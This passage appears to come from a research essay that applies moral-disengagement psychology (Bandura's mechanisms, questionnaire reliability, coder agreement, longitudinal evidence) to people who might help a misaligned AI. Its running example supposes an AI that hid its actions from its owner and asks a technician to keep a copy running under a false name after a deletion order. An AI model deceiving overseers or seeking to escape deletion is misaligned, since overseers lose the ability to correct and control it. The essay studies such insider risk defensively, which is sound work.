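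Kulveit's theory can at least be tested. He expects the tension to be strongest among people close to AI development, so successionism should be more common among them than among outsiders who know just as much about AI. Even if it is, people who already liked successionism may have gone to work in AI because of it. To check for this, researchers would need to ask the same people about their views before and after they took the job.

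### A motive never refutes an argument

Suppose a man selling his house says the roof is sound. His motive is a good reason to inspect the roof, but his claim may still be true. If nobody can inspect it, the buyer has to rely on his word, and then his motive matters a great deal.

The same goes for successionism. Kulveit may be right about why people believe it, and that would be a reason to give their confidence little weight. But their motives don't affect the strength of their arguments about consciousness and consent, since people can believe something true because it is convenient, and can be sincere but wrong.

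Anyone who has to judge a sympathizer needs to answer the sympathizer's argument and also find out what purpose it serves for them. The procedure below is only for the second task.

### A procedure in five steps

1. **Identify the standard the person professes.** It has to be their own standard, not the investigator's. It is best to look for what they said or did before the case came up, such as a complaint they once made about somebody else's dishonesty. If they never held the standard, they haven't disengaged from it, although they may still be dangerous.

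2. **Check whether they apply it evenly.** Would they accept the same conduct from a person they dislike, or for a cause they oppose? The delinquents who spared their friends knew what it was like to be robbed. An exception that always benefits the same side needs an explanation.

3. **Check whether the reason came before the act.** Messages, notes and logs are better evidence than memory. A reason that first appears afterwards can't have caused the act. One that appears beforehand may still be an excuse, particularly if it turned up an hour earlier, when the person already wanted to say yes.

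4. **Look for information they avoided.** This means something relevant that they knew about and could easily have read or asked. It helps to see whether they also skipped information that might have supported them, as a tired or busy person would.

5. **Ask what would change their mind.** The answer should be specific enough that it could actually happen. If it has already happened, did they reconsider, or did they produce a new reason for the same conclusion?

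No single answer is decisive, and the steps don't add up to a score. The procedure's error rates are unknown because nobody has tried it on people whose real motives were known independently, and it is hard to see how anyone could find such a group.

The procedure could wrongly flag many sincere people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 employees of an AI company defend successionism, and that 20 of them are morally disengaged and 80 are sincere. If the procedure correctly flags 80% of the disengaged employees and wrongly flags 20% of the sincere ones, it flags 16 people from each group, so half of the people flagged are sincere. An investigator should therefore use the results to decide what to ask next, not to punish anyone for an opinion.

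### Two technicians

Imagine two versions of the technician, Dana and Ruth. Both leave the copy running under a false name and say they did it because the AI may be able to suffer.

Dana once reported a colleague for mislabeling a job to hide a mistake, so she plainly thinks that is wrong. She has deleted other AI models without comment. The logs show that she created the backup job at 1:10, and she first mentioned suffering in a message to a friend at 1:40. She never opened the engineers' list of the files the AI had accessed. When investigators tell her that the engineers would gladly have stored a switched-off copy, she replies that the company only cares about money and doesn't say she wishes she had asked.

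Everything here points toward disengagement, but most of it could also have an innocent explanation. No AI had asked Dana for help before, and people sometimes discover what they believe in an emergency. The change of subject is the hardest part to explain innocently, because a switched-off copy would have addressed the concern she says she acted on.

Ruth has argued for two years that nobody should delete an AI that might suffer. Last year she accepted a reprimand for refusing to delete a model she found unpleasant. On the night of the deletion order, she reads the engineers' list and calls to ask them to store a switched-off copy. When they refuse, she hides a copy, and in the morning she tells them where it is. She says she would have obeyed if they had agreed to store it, and that she would respect a colleague who did the same for a cause she hated.

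Ruth seems sincere about the AI's welfare, but she also believes it is wrong to expose strangers to a danger they never agreed to. The investigators should go through the steps again for that second standard. When they ask about the danger, she calls it "speculative", although the AI's suffering is speculative too. If she can't explain why she treats the two differently, she may be disengaging from her standard about strangers, even if she is sincere about the AI's welfare.

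Her employer would have good reason to take away both women's access to the machines. It might have more reason to worry about Ruth, who has told everyone she would do it again.

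## Measuring moral disengagement

Investigators could tell Dana and Ruth apart because both women left logs and messages. Researchers who study hundreds of people usually use a questionnaire instead, on which people rate how far they agree with a list of excuses for bad behavior. The answers can show that one group accepts excuses more readily than another, but reveal much less about why a particular person did something.

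### Excuses for children and for adults

The best-known questionnaire comes from Bandura and colleagues, who gave it to 799 pupils aged 10 to 15 near Rome. It has 32 statements, four for each mechanism, and the pupils rated each on a three-point scale from agreement to disagreement. The researchers had first tested a larger set of statements on 815 pupils, then rewritten the ambiguous ones and dropped those that didn't fit the others for the same mechanism.

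Statements about teasing and schoolyard fights don't suit adults, so Moore, Detert and colleagues developed an adult version in *Why Employees Do Bad Things* (2012). They began with 74 statements, tested them on 454 people in full-time jobs, and eventually kept eight, one for each mechanism. People rate each statement from 1 to 7, and their score is the average. The table gives examples from both questionnaires, some shortened.

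| Mechanism | For children (Bandura and colleagues) | For adults (Moore and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | It is alright to fight to protect your friends | It is okay to spread rumors to defend people you care about |
| Euphemistic labeling | Taking a bicycle without permission is just "borrowing it" | Taking something without permission is okay if you're just borrowing it |
| Advantageous comparison | Insulting a classmate is okay because beating him is worse | Others misrepresent themselves grossly, so inflating your credentials a bit is hardly a sin |
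| Displacement of responsibility | Kids can't be blamed for misbehaving if friends pressured them | People aren't accountable for questionable things that an authority told them to do |
| Diffusion of responsibility | It is unfair to blame a child for a small part in a group's harm | People can't be blamed for technically wrong things that all their friends do |
| Distortion of consequences | Teasing someone does not really hurt them | Taking credit for other people's ideas is no big deal |
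| Dehumanization | Some people deserve to be treated like animals | Some people need rough treatment because they lack feelings that can be hurt |
| Attribution of blame | Kids who get mistreated usually deserve it | People who get mistreated have usually brought it on themselves |

Other researchers have written questionnaires for particular groups or topics, including athletes, computer hackers and supporters of the death penalty. *Moral Disengagement as a Self-Regulatory Cognitive Process of Transgressions* (Concha-Salgado, Ramírez and colleagues, 2022) reviews many versions of Bandura's scale and adds a ten-item version for Chilean teenagers. The versions differ in length and offer three to ten possible answers, so comparing scores from different studies tells you little.

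Some scales measure collective moral disengagement, meaning justifications that the members of a group share. One way to do this is to ask each member how many of the others would accept a given excuse. If half the staff of a data center say that everybody there would excuse helping the AI, and half say that nobody would, the average suggests a moderate shared view even though the staff disagree. Researchers therefore need to check that members agree before describing a group by its average. Moore's questionnaire measures moral disengagement in individual workers, not an organization's culture.

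### How reliable is a score?

Researchers usually report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. It normally ranges from 0 to 1, and many researchers want at least 0.70. Alpha was 0.82 for Bandura's 32 statements and 0.80 for Moore's eight.

These figures look equally good, but adding statements raises alpha even if they have little in common. For k statements with an average correlation of r, alpha is roughly

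α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The implied average correlation between Bandura's statements is only about 0.12, compared with 0.33 between Moore's. A child who agreed with one of Bandura's excuses was therefore only slightly more likely than other children to agree with another.

An alpha of 0.80 is good enough for comparing groups but not for judging one employee. Ramos-Villagrasa, Fernández-del-Río and colleagues (2025), in *The role of propensity to moral disengagement*, gave Moore's statements to 405 employees and added up each person's answers, so scores could run from 8 to 56. The average was 16, with a standard deviation of 7.4. The typical error in one person's score is therefore 7.4 × √(1 − 0.80), or about 3.3 points. Someone who scores 16 could easily have a true score between about 10 and 22, from near the bottom of the scale to well above average.

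### Why a total can't identify the mechanism

Researchers use factor analysis to estimate how many underlying tendencies would explain which answers go together. If dehumanization were a separate tendency, people's answers to the four dehumanization statements would correlate much more strongly with each other than with their answers about, say, euphemisms.

Bandura and colleagues found a single factor rather than such clusters, and it explained only 16.2% of the variation in the pupils' answers. Moore and colleagues found that a one-factor model and an eight-factor model fit their data about equally well, and they chose the one-factor model because it was simpler.

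Not every study gets this result. In *Disengaging from Evil*, a study of teenagers, a single factor fit the 32 statements poorly until the researchers dropped 11 of them. *Moral Disengagement, Dark Triad and Face Mask Wearing during the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports three factors beneath a general one. These three don't match Bandura's four points, since one of them combines moral justification and euphemistic labeling with distortion of consequences. The number of factors seems to depend on the sample and the version of the questionnaire, but studies repeatedly find a broad tendency to accept excuses.

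A total score measures that broad tendency, but people with the same total can differ in which justifications they accept. Suppose one employee strongly agrees (7) with Moore's statements on dehumanization and blame and strongly disagrees (1) with the other six, for a total of 20. Another answers 3 to four statements and 2 to the other four, which also totals 20. The first may despise certain people, while the second is mildly tolerant of everything.

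Scoring each mechanism separately is the obvious remedy, but the separate scores are unreliable. Moore and colleagues found that sets of two or three statements for one mechanism had a reliability far below 0.70. *How legal motivation buffers the effects of moral disengagement on school bullying*, a Chinese survey of college students, found higher reliability with Bandura's 32 statements. Alpha was 0.935 for all 32 and between 0.586 and 0.756 for the eight mechanisms, with an average of 0.69. But by the formula above, four statements picked at random would reach about 0.64, so the statements for one mechanism had little more in common with each other than with the rest.

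Researchers also disagree about which mechanism some excuses belong to. The excuse that all one's friends do it counts as displacement of responsibility in Bandura's questionnaire but as diffusion of responsibility in Moore's. *The relationship between parenting style and bystander's promotion of cyberbullying* lists seven of its eight sample statements under different mechanisms than Bandura does. For example, it puts "Some people deserve to be treated like animals" under distortion of consequences. This may be a mistake in the write-up. If the researchers also scored the answers this way, the total would be unaffected but the scores for individual mechanisms would be meaningless.

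None of this shows that the eight mechanisms are one. A person who is open to using all eight may have used only one of them on a particular occasion, and their general openness doesn't tell you which.

### A standing tendency or a single decision?

These questionnaires mostly measure propensity, a person's standing tendency to disengage. The process of moral disengagement occurs when someone talks themselves out of condemning a particular act. The two differ as being short-tempered differs from being angry right now.

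In a 2021 review, Schaefer and Bouwmeester complain that researchers often ignore the difference between moral disengagement as a process and as a lasting tendency. Of the 56 papers on organizations they examined, 16 confused the two, often by describing the process and then measuring the tendency. Bandura objected to treating moral disengagement as a character trait, although his own 1996 questionnaire measured how prone children were to it.

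In *The Relationship Between Fear of COVID-19 and Online Aggressive Behavior*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2021) asked 2,799 Chinese students about their fear of the virus, their acceptance of excuses and their behavior online. They concluded that fear promotes moral disengagement, which in turn promotes aggression, and they describe disengagement as something that changes with a person's emotions. But the students answered only once, and the excuses were general ones about small lies and theft, so the survey can't show that fear changed anyone's thinking. Perhaps students who readily accept excuses are also more fearful for some other reason.

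To study the process, researchers have to ask about a particular act, preferably more than once. Before the AI writes to the technician, they could ask her what she thinks of keeping a copy, then ask again after she reads its message and once more after she decides. If she calls it wrong at first and harmless an hour later, they would still have to find out whether an excuse or new information changed her judgment.

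Someone who scores low on a general moral disengagement questionnaire may still make excuses in a particular case. For example, she may reject every excuse for gossip, theft and padding a résumé but accept one for helping an AI she likes with a harmful project. Bandura's theory predicts this kind of selective lapse in decent people.

### Answers that look good, and honest approval

Most people reject nearly every excuse. The employees in the study by Ramos-Villagrasa and colleagues gave an average answer of 2 out of 7, and Ye and colleagues report an average of 1.37 out of 5. These people may have high standards, or they may be choosing the answers that look good.

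Moore and colleagues tested whether moral disengagement scores were affected by people's desire to make a good impression. They used statements that hardly anyone can truthfully endorse, such as never resenting a request to return a favor. People who endorse many of these statements are probably trying to look good. In three samples, this tendency correlated with moral disengagement at 0.05, −0.16 and −0.05. Even the strongest of these correlations explains less than 3% of the differences in scores.

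That is reassuring for research, in which participants have little to lose, but not for an employer who uses the questionnaire to hire or investigate staff. Anyone whose job is at stake can see that it won't help to agree that some people lack feelings.

Agreeing with an item on Bandura's questionnaire always counts as disengagement, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read get higher scores. This tendency also makes answers to different items correlate, which could account for part of the single factor.

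Some people agree with a statement because they see nothing wrong with the act it describes. Dahl and Waltzer raised this objection to the statement about protecting friends. It also applies to one of Bandura's statements on euphemistic labeling, that it isn't bad to "get high" once in a while, because some people have no moral objection to drugs.

Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about the same act with and without the excuse. Suppose two people rate "It's okay to hide the copy because it can't hurt anyone" at 6 out of 7. The first rates "It's okay to hide the copy" at 2, so the excuse makes a large difference to him. The second also rates it at 6, so she approves of the act even without the excuse. Only the first person's ratings suggest moral disengagement, and even he may simply think harmlessness is a good reason.

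### A questionnaire about helping an AI

No published questionnaire appears to measure moral disengagement in people who help an AI against its owner's wishes. The closest is in *Plagiarism or Productivity?* (2026), which covers students' excuses for using ChatGPT in academic writing. The questionnaire has three statements for each of five mechanisms and leaves out advantageous comparison, diffusion of responsibility and dehumanization. *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* links moral disengagement to improper use of AI in the general population. People in both studies use AI for their own purposes, so their excuses differ from those of a sympathizer, who helps the AI with its purposes.

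*Development and Validation of a Scale to Assess Moral Disengagement* (Stoll-Kleemann, Franikowski and Nicolai, 2023) may offer a better model. Its questionnaire is about behavior that causes high carbon emissions, where the harm is also delayed and spread over many strangers.

A questionnaire about AI should start by describing one act, so that all respondents have the same act in mind. It could say, "An AI has hidden its actions from its owner, who orders its deletion. An employee secretly leaves one copy running." The statements below refer to this case. They are only a starting point, and nobody has validated them.

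| What it is meant to measure | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Deceiving the owner is right because it protects a new form of life | The employee is serving progress, which matters more than honesty |
| Euphemistic labeling | The employee is really just keeping a backup | This isn't disobedience, only giving the AI some room |
| Advantageous comparison | Next to what humans do to animals, hiding a copy is trivial | AI companies do far worse things than this |
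| Displacement of responsibility | If the AI suggested it, the AI is to blame for what follows | Nobody can blame an employee for trusting a smarter mind |
| Diffusion of responsibility | So many people built this AI that one employee hardly matters | If others are helping it too, no single helper is responsible |
| Distortion of consequences | One copy on a spare machine can't really hurt anyone | People who warn about hidden copies are exaggerating |
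| Dehumanization | Human losses count for little beside what AI could become | People who can't keep up with AI don't deserve much concern |
| Attribution of blame | If the AI harms people who tried to delete it, they asked for it | Humanity has earned whatever an AI does to it |
| Sincere conviction | Nobody should delete an AI that may suffer, even one they dislike | The employee should do this even if everyone finds out |
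| The person's own standards | It is wrong to deceive an employer about a serious danger | It is wrong to expose strangers to a risk they never accepted |
| Approval without a reason | It is okay to leave the copy running | I would do the same |

Researchers should ask about people's standards first, preferably on another day, because someone who has just excused the employee may adjust their standards to match. Researchers should also reverse some statements, such as "An employee who follows an AI's advice is still fully responsible." Agreeing with these would lower the disengagement score, so a habit of agreeing would no longer raise it.

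The next step is to test the wording. Concha-Salgado and colleagues had three experts review their translation and then asked 73 students whether any word or statement was confusing. For a questionnaire about AI, it would also help to shuffle the statements and ask people who know the eight mechanisms to sort them by mechanism. If half of them put "AI companies do far worse things than this" under attribution of blame instead of advantageous comparison, the statement needs rewriting.

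Several hundred people should then answer the questionnaire, including some who favor successionism, because otherwise nearly everyone may disagree with every statement. Two statements per mechanism are enough for this trial but too few to score each mechanism reliably. If the statements correlate about as strongly as those in the Chinese survey, each mechanism would need at least four or five to reach an alpha of 0.70.

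Above all, the factor analysis would show whether the statements on sincere conviction form a separate factor from the excuses. If all the statements form a single factor, the questionnaire probably measures how much people like AI, and researchers shouldn't call it a measure of moral disengagement. If the two kinds of statement separate, researchers should confirm this with a new group, because a pattern in one sample may be a coincidence. They could also check whether people answer in ways that make them look good. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) does this by comparing a new AI-related scale with 13 true-or-false statements about improbable virtues.

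Finally, researchers need to compare people's questionnaire answers with a choice they make. Moore and colleagues asked 304 business students to imagine that they were junior traders whose boss wanted them to fax false information to a client. Of those who replied, 18% wrote that they would send it, and students with higher moral disengagement scores were more likely to say they would. This is closer to conduct than agreeing with a statement, but the students still only described what they would do.

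An experiment on AI could go further by having participants work a shift in a simulated data center. They would receive a deletion order with the reasons for it, then a message from the AI asking them to hide a copy. They could delete it, hide it or ask a supervisor. To make the risk real, the researchers could tell them truthfully that a hidden copy has a one-in-ten chance of costing another participant their bonus. The questionnaire would be useful if it were better than the two statements about plain approval at predicting who hid the copy.

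### Coding what people write

Sympathizers are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire for an investigator, but they may have written posts or messages. Researchers can code these, which means sorting the statements into categories according to written rules.

The coding rules should define each mechanism, give examples and explain how to decide difficult cases. For example, "The company made this thing, so it's their fault" could be attribution of blame or displacement of responsibility. Coders can treat it as attribution of blame if the writer blames the people who would suffer the harm, and as displacement if the writer blames someone who gave the instruction. Coders also need a category for arguments that contain no excuse. Without it, they will have to force a careful argument about AI consciousness into one of the eight mechanisms.

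*PRISON* (2025), a study of the criminal potential of language models, gives three criteria for coding a sentence as moral disengagement. The speaker must be mainly responsible according to the known facts, must imply in the response that someone or something else is more to blame, and must state in recorded thoughts that the aim is to reduce responsibility or justify the wrong. The researchers could apply the last criterion only because they had the model's written thoughts. Nobody has such a record for the technician, so coders can tell that her message contains an excuse but not that she needed it to quiet her conscience. Because the criteria focus on shifting blame, they would also miss someone who says "I'm only keeping a backup."

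Two people should code the same statements without consulting each other. Suppose they read 100 statements, decide whether each contains moral disengagement, and agree on 80. Some of that agreement could be due to chance. If each said yes to a random half of the statements, they would both say yes to about 25 and both say no to about 25, and so agree on about 50.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is

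κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

The coders agreed on 30 more statements than expected by chance, out of a possible 50, which gives a kappa of 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The same 80% agreement can be worthless when excuses are rare. Suppose each coder finds moral disengagement in 10 of the 100 statements, and they pick entirely different ones. They still agree on 80 statements, but only because neither coder picked them. Chance agreement is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11.

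Researchers often call a kappa of 0.60 moderate. With that level of agreement, they could cautiously compare, say, two online forums, but they shouldn't accuse someone over one message. Because the estimate comes from only 100 statements, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.44 and 0.76. The coders should discuss the 20 statements on which they differed, improve the rules and try again on new statements. If they want to report individual mechanisms, they need a separate kappa for each, because they may agree easily about dehumanization but hardly ever about euphemisms.

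Kappa measures agreement between coders, so they can have a perfect kappa and still be wrong. Two people who find successionism repugnant might both code every argument for it as dehumanization. At least one coder should therefore be someone who finds the view plausible.

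## Whether moral disengagement causes harmful conduct

People who accept more excuses on these questionnaires also report more harmful behavior. The excuses may make it easier to do harm. But people may also adopt them after doing harm, to feel better about it, and something else, such as bad company, may encourage both the excuses and the harm.

### How strong the link is

Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel (2014), in *Moral Disengagement Among Children and Youth*, combined 27 samples totaling 17,776 people aged 8 to 18. Moral disengagement correlated with aggression at 0.28, and the true average probably lies between 0.23 and 0.32. The link did not differ between boys and girls or between kinds of aggression. It was almost twice as strong in adolescents as in children, according to *Longitudinal Links of Individual and Collective Morality with Adolescents' Peer Aggression*.

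Two later reviews covered more people. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between moral disengagement and bullying roles* (Killer, Bussey and colleagues, 2019) found a positive link with bullying in 47 samples with 43,809 children and adolescents. *Moral disengagement in youth* (Luo and Bussey, 2023) combined 157 studies of 118,501 young people and found a link with wrongdoing in general. The three reviews probably share many studies, so they are not independent confirmations.

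For adults, the best summary is *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences* by Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022). Employees who morally disengage more also commit more misconduct, help less beyond their formal duties, and perform worse. Moral disengagement had predictive power beyond narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, so it isn't just another name for those traits. The link seems about as strong as in young people, or a little stronger. In *Withstanding Moral Disengagement*, Paciello, Fida and colleagues (2022) cited this meta-analysis when they predicted effects of 0.30 to 0.40 in their own study of employees.

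*A Meta-Analysis of Employee Unethical Pro-Organisational Behaviour* (2026) is more relevant to helpers, because it covers wrongdoing meant to benefit an employer, such as hiding a product's defects from customers. It combines 410 studies, covering 140,808 people. Employees did more of this wrongdoing if they felt drawn to their organization, and also if they felt pressured by it. Moral disengagement better explained the wrongdoing of those who felt pressured, while identifying with the organization better explained that of those who felt drawn to it, as Haslam and Reicher would expect. If the same is true of AI, a helper who is fond of an AI may need fewer excuses than one who feels pressured into helping.

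### What a correlation of 0.3 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that is associated with variation in the other. A correlation of 0.3 between moral disengagement and harmful behavior therefore means that 9% of the variation in harmful behavior (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) is associated with variation in moral disengagement. The other 91% is associated with other things, including measurement error.

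Suppose 100 people are morally disengaged and 100 are not, and that half of the 200 have harmed somebody. If the correlation between disengagement and harming somebody is 0.3, then 65 of the disengaged people have harmed somebody, compared with 35 of the others.

This example treats people as either disengaged or not, whereas real scores run along a scale. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and we split each at the middle, the difference is smaller. The share of highly disengaged people who also score high on harmful behavior is then

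1/2 + arcsin(0.3) / π ≈ 0.60

About 60% of highly disengaged employees would therefore behave worse than average. A company with 10,000 employees might find that difference worth acting on. But a manager who assumed that every highly disengaged employee behaves worse than average would be wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

### Which comes first?

Paciello and colleagues surveyed Italian employees three times, a month apart. They began with 1,308 people but could afford to follow up only about half each time, so 320 answered the last survey. The employees reported how often they did things like calling in sick when they were well.

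Misconduct in the first survey predicted moral disengagement in the second (0.49, where 0 would mean no relationship). Disengagement in the second survey predicted misconduct in the third (0.32), even after the researchers controlled for earlier misconduct. This looks like a loop in which people who misbehave find excuses for it, which makes them more likely to misbehave again.

The first half of the loop is less certain than the second, because the researchers did not account for how disengaged people were at the start. Those who misbehaved may already have been highly disengaged. Disengagement strongly predicted misconduct among employees who doubted they could resist temptation (0.60), but did not significantly predict it among those who were confident they could (0.15).

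Studies of adolescents give mixed answers about whether moral disengagement comes before harmful conduct or after it. In *Moral disengagement and defender self efficacy*, which followed 1,346 Swedish students, those who were more disengaged in seventh grade were more likely to side with bullies in eighth grade (0.19). This is one of the few studies about people who help someone else do harm. In *Aggression, Moral Disengagement and Empathy*, Falla, Romera and Ortega-Ruiz (2021) found that among 1,810 students, aggression came first, then several kinds of disengagement, then lower empathy. *Moral emotions and moral disengagement* reports effects in both directions.

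Most studies that follow people over time compare them with one another, which can mislead. Suppose Tom is always more disengaged and more aggressive than Anna. His disengagement in May will then predict his aggression in November, even if disengagement and aggression have never affected each other. Adjusting for his earlier aggression helps, but a single survey is an imperfect measure of how aggressive he usually is. A stricter test is whether Tom is more aggressive than usual after a period when he was more disengaged than usual.

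For *Bullying Perpetration, Moral Disengagement and Need for Popularity*, Romera, Ortega-Ruiz and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,017 Spanish adolescents four times at six-month intervals. Students who were more morally disengaged than their classmates bullied more six months later. But when the researchers compared each student with their own usual level, disengagement didn't predict later bullying, and bullying didn't predict later disengagement.

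When students cared more about popularity than they usually did, they were more morally disengaged and more likely to bully six months later. Wanting to be popular could therefore cause both, although its effect on disengagement disappeared when the researchers grouped students by school instead of by class.

Ribeaud and Eisner (2015), in *The Nature of the Association Between Moral Neutralization and Aggression*, got a similar result with 1,032 young people surveyed at about age 11 and again at nearly 14. They treated moral disengagement and Sykes and Matza's neutralization as versions of the same thing. Young people who became readier to make excuses also became more aggressive, and the other changes in their lives that the researchers measured did not explain this. But once the researchers accounted for each person's starting levels, neither readiness to make excuses nor aggression at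 the first survey had much effect on the other at the second; both effects were close to zero.

Ribeaud and Eisner conclude that excuses and aggression affect each other over short periods. That makes sense if disengagement is something people do in a particular situation. An excuse that helps a boy hit somebody one day might not affect what he does months later, so its effect wouldn't be detected in surveys months or years apart.

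However, excuses and aggression would also rise together if a new group of friends encouraged both. This is plausible because people do pick up excuses from those around them. *A short-term longitudinal study on the development of moral disengagement among schoolchildren* (Bjärehed, Sjögren and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,373 Swedish pupils in 108 classes. Pupils whose classmates commonly made excuses for aggression tended to be more morally disengaged a year later, even after accounting for their earlier disengagement.

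### Changing the situation

Experiments can separate these explanations better than surveys, because the researcher decides who faces which situation. Thornberg, Daremark and colleagues (2020), in *Situationally Selective Activation of Moral Disengagement Mechanisms in School Bullying*, asked 706 Swedish students aged 10 to 20 to imagine teasing someone weaker than themselves in four situations. After each one, the students rated 16 excuses from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These are some of the average ratings:

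| Mechanism | Victim had been mean to a friend | Victim was likable | A group did the teasing | An audience laughed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution of blame | 3.47 | 1.38 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| Moral justification | 2.72 | 1.45 | 1.53 | 1.61 |
| Diffusion of responsibility | 1.97 | 1.65 | 2.14 | 1.97 |
| Euphemistic labeling | 2.09 | 2.24 | 2.08 | 2.31 |
| All eight mechanisms | 2.36 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.92 |

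The same students answered every time, so differences between people can't explain the results. They tended to accept whichever excuse fit the situation. When the victim was likable, for example, they found it hard to blame him but could still say they were only joking.

But the experiment can't show that excuses lead to bullying, because everyone was told to imagine that they were already bullying. Dahl and Waltzer could also object to the highest figure in the table. A victim who had been mean to a friend really had done something wrong, so some of the blame may have been an honest judgment.

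To test whether excuses cause harm, researchers have to offer an excuse to randomly chosen people and observe what they do. Several experiments come close to this. People behaved worse when they heard victims called "animalistic", when they decided in a group whether to spare mice, and when they read advice to lie about a die roll. Because researchers assigned people to conditions at random, we can't attribute these differences to some people being nastier than others.

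Each of these situations did more than offer an excuse. Calling people rotten also makes them less likable. In a group of eight, one person's refusal really is unlikely to save the mice. Advice to lie suggests that other people think lying is normal. So these experiments are good evidence that such situations lead people to do more harm, but weaker evidence that they do so by easing people's consciences.

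A better experiment would also measure, before people act, how guilty they expect to feel. If excuses work as Bandura says, they should lower expected guilt, and the people whose expected guilt falls most should do more harm. In the workplace meta-analysis by Ogunfowora and colleagues, employees who disengaged more were less likely to notice a moral problem, judged misconduct less harshly and expected less guilt, and these differences helped explain why they misbehaved more. These correlations fit Bandura's account but don't establish the order in which these things happened.

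### Guilt that comes back

In the same meta-analysis, employees who disengaged more expected less guilt before misconduct but felt more guilt and shame afterward. The second result fits poorly with Bandura's theory.

In three studies, Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2023, *Do moral disengagers experience guilt following workplace misconduct?*) found that people with a stronger tendency to morally disengage felt guiltier after mistreating colleagues, behaving unethically at work, or cheating in a way the researchers could verify. They were also more emotionally exhausted and worse at ignoring distractions.

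A fourth study suggests why. The guilt appeared when people made few or no excuses immediately after the misconduct. When they did make new excuses then, those with a stronger tendency to disengage felt less guilty than others. An excuse may therefore help someone decide to do wrong but stop easing their guilt afterwards unless they make new ones. The prison guard who assisted at executions described something similar when he said that, in the early days, he thought about them after he got home.

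There is also a simpler possibility. People who disengage easily may do worse things, in which case they have more to feel guilty about.

*Moral emotions and moral disengagement* seems to contradict these findings, because its more disengaged adolescents reported less guilt and shame over time. But the study measured these feelings by asking about six stories, not about something the adolescents had just done, so its result is closer to the finding about expected guilt.

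Expected guilt matters more for preventing harm than guilt felt afterward, because it comes before the act. *The Relation of Moral Emotion Attributions to Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior* is a meta-analysis of 42 studies with 8,009 children and adolescents. It found a modest link (0.39 standard deviations) between the moral feelings they expected to have after doing wrong and how antisocially they behaved. The link was stronger when researchers asked children how they would feel themselves than when they asked about a character in a story.

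People may find it hardest to keep justifying what they did after a serious wrong. Luo (2025), in *Moral disengagement and mental health*, argues that disengagement spares people distress only while they can sustain it. If it fails after they have deeply violated their own standards, they may suffer moral injury, a lasting distress over something they did. The evidence for this is still thin, as the study that followed such symptoms over time had only 75 participants, aged 17 to 23.

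Bandura's claim that disengagement removes guilt is therefore too broad. Disengagement seems to reduce the guilt people expect to feel, but it reduces what they feel afterwards only if they keep making excuses. So if Dana felt terrible the next day, that wouldn't show that she had acted without an excuse. A helper whose guilt returns by the next morning might even confess while the engineers can still find the copy, unless she has thought of another excuse by then.

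### Reasons for caution

Most of the surveys ask people to report both their excuses and their conduct. A boy willing to admit that he hits people is probably also willing to admit that he sees little wrong with it. Gini and colleagues found larger correlations in studies that measured both by the same method, so some of the 0.28 correlation may result from how the studies measured them.

The questions about excuses and the questions about bullying can also overlap. In Romera's survey, one excuse was that hitting obnoxious classmates just teaches them a lesson, and one statement about bullying was "I have hit someone." Someone who agrees with the first has nearly admitted the second, so the overlap can make the link between excuses and bullying look stronger than it is. Imprecise questionnaires have the opposite effect, because random errors hide part of a real link, and nobody knows how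 far the two problems cancel out.

The classic experiments measured conduct directly, but researchers can now repeat the harshest ones only in milder forms. Versions of Milgram's experiment that stop at 150 volts can't show whether people today would go to 450.

Paciello and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Lisa Shu, Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman as evidence that misconduct leads to moral disengagement. In 2021, a journal retracted a different paper on dishonesty by the same three researchers and two others, after outsiders found strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the data in one of its experiments. The retraction doesn't show that anything is wrong with the 2011 paper, but it is a reason to rely more on findings that independent teams have repeated, such as the correlation between disengagement and misconduct. The claim that cheating makes people more disengaged has less independent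 support.

### From school bullying to grave acts

Few studies look at people who have done serious harm. *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms*, a review of research on prisoners' thinking, describes a study that followed 1,169 serious juvenile offenders. Those whose moral disengagement fell also committed fewer offenses, while those who remained highly disengaged tended to keep offending. Decrop and McCart (2026), in *It's Okay, Everyone Else Is Doing It*, analyzed 11 surveys of 1,354 young American offenders over seven years. Their moral disengagement and their friends' lawbreaking declined together. The two samples probably overlap heavily, so they provide less evidence than two separate samples would. In both studies, growing up or finding more law-abiding friends could have reduced both moral disengagement and crime.

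The link may also be weaker among offenders than among ordinary schoolchildren. *Youth psychopathic traits and delinquent behavior among adolescents* studied teenagers in Saudi social observation centers and found a coefficient of only 0.15 between disengagement and delinquency in a model that included psychopathic traits.

None of this research covers treason, sabotage or helping an AI escape. Such acts are so rare that even if they were strongly linked to moral disengagement, it would be a poor way to predict whether any one person would commit them. In an invented example, if ten of 10,000 data center workers would secretly help a misaligned AI, and all ten were in the more disengaged half, the other 4,990 people in that half would still not help it.

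It is also unclear whether the link would be stronger or weaker for grave acts. Someone who needs no excuse to take a stapler home from work might need a strong one to betray their country, which would make disengagement more important. But people who do grave things for a cause may sincerely believe they are right and so need no excuse. Fiske and Rai think this is true of most violent people. Bandura's examples of soldiers and terrorists can't settle the question because they cover only people who acted, not similar people who refused.

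The technician's case is unusual because her act is so much smaller than its possible results. She would put a false name on a backup job and say nothing about it. Studies of employees cover this kind of ordinary dishonesty, so they are some guide to how she might justify it to herself. But unlike the employees who called in sick when they were well, she does not have a rough idea of the harm she would be doing.

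## Which mechanisms would most help people side with a misaligned AI

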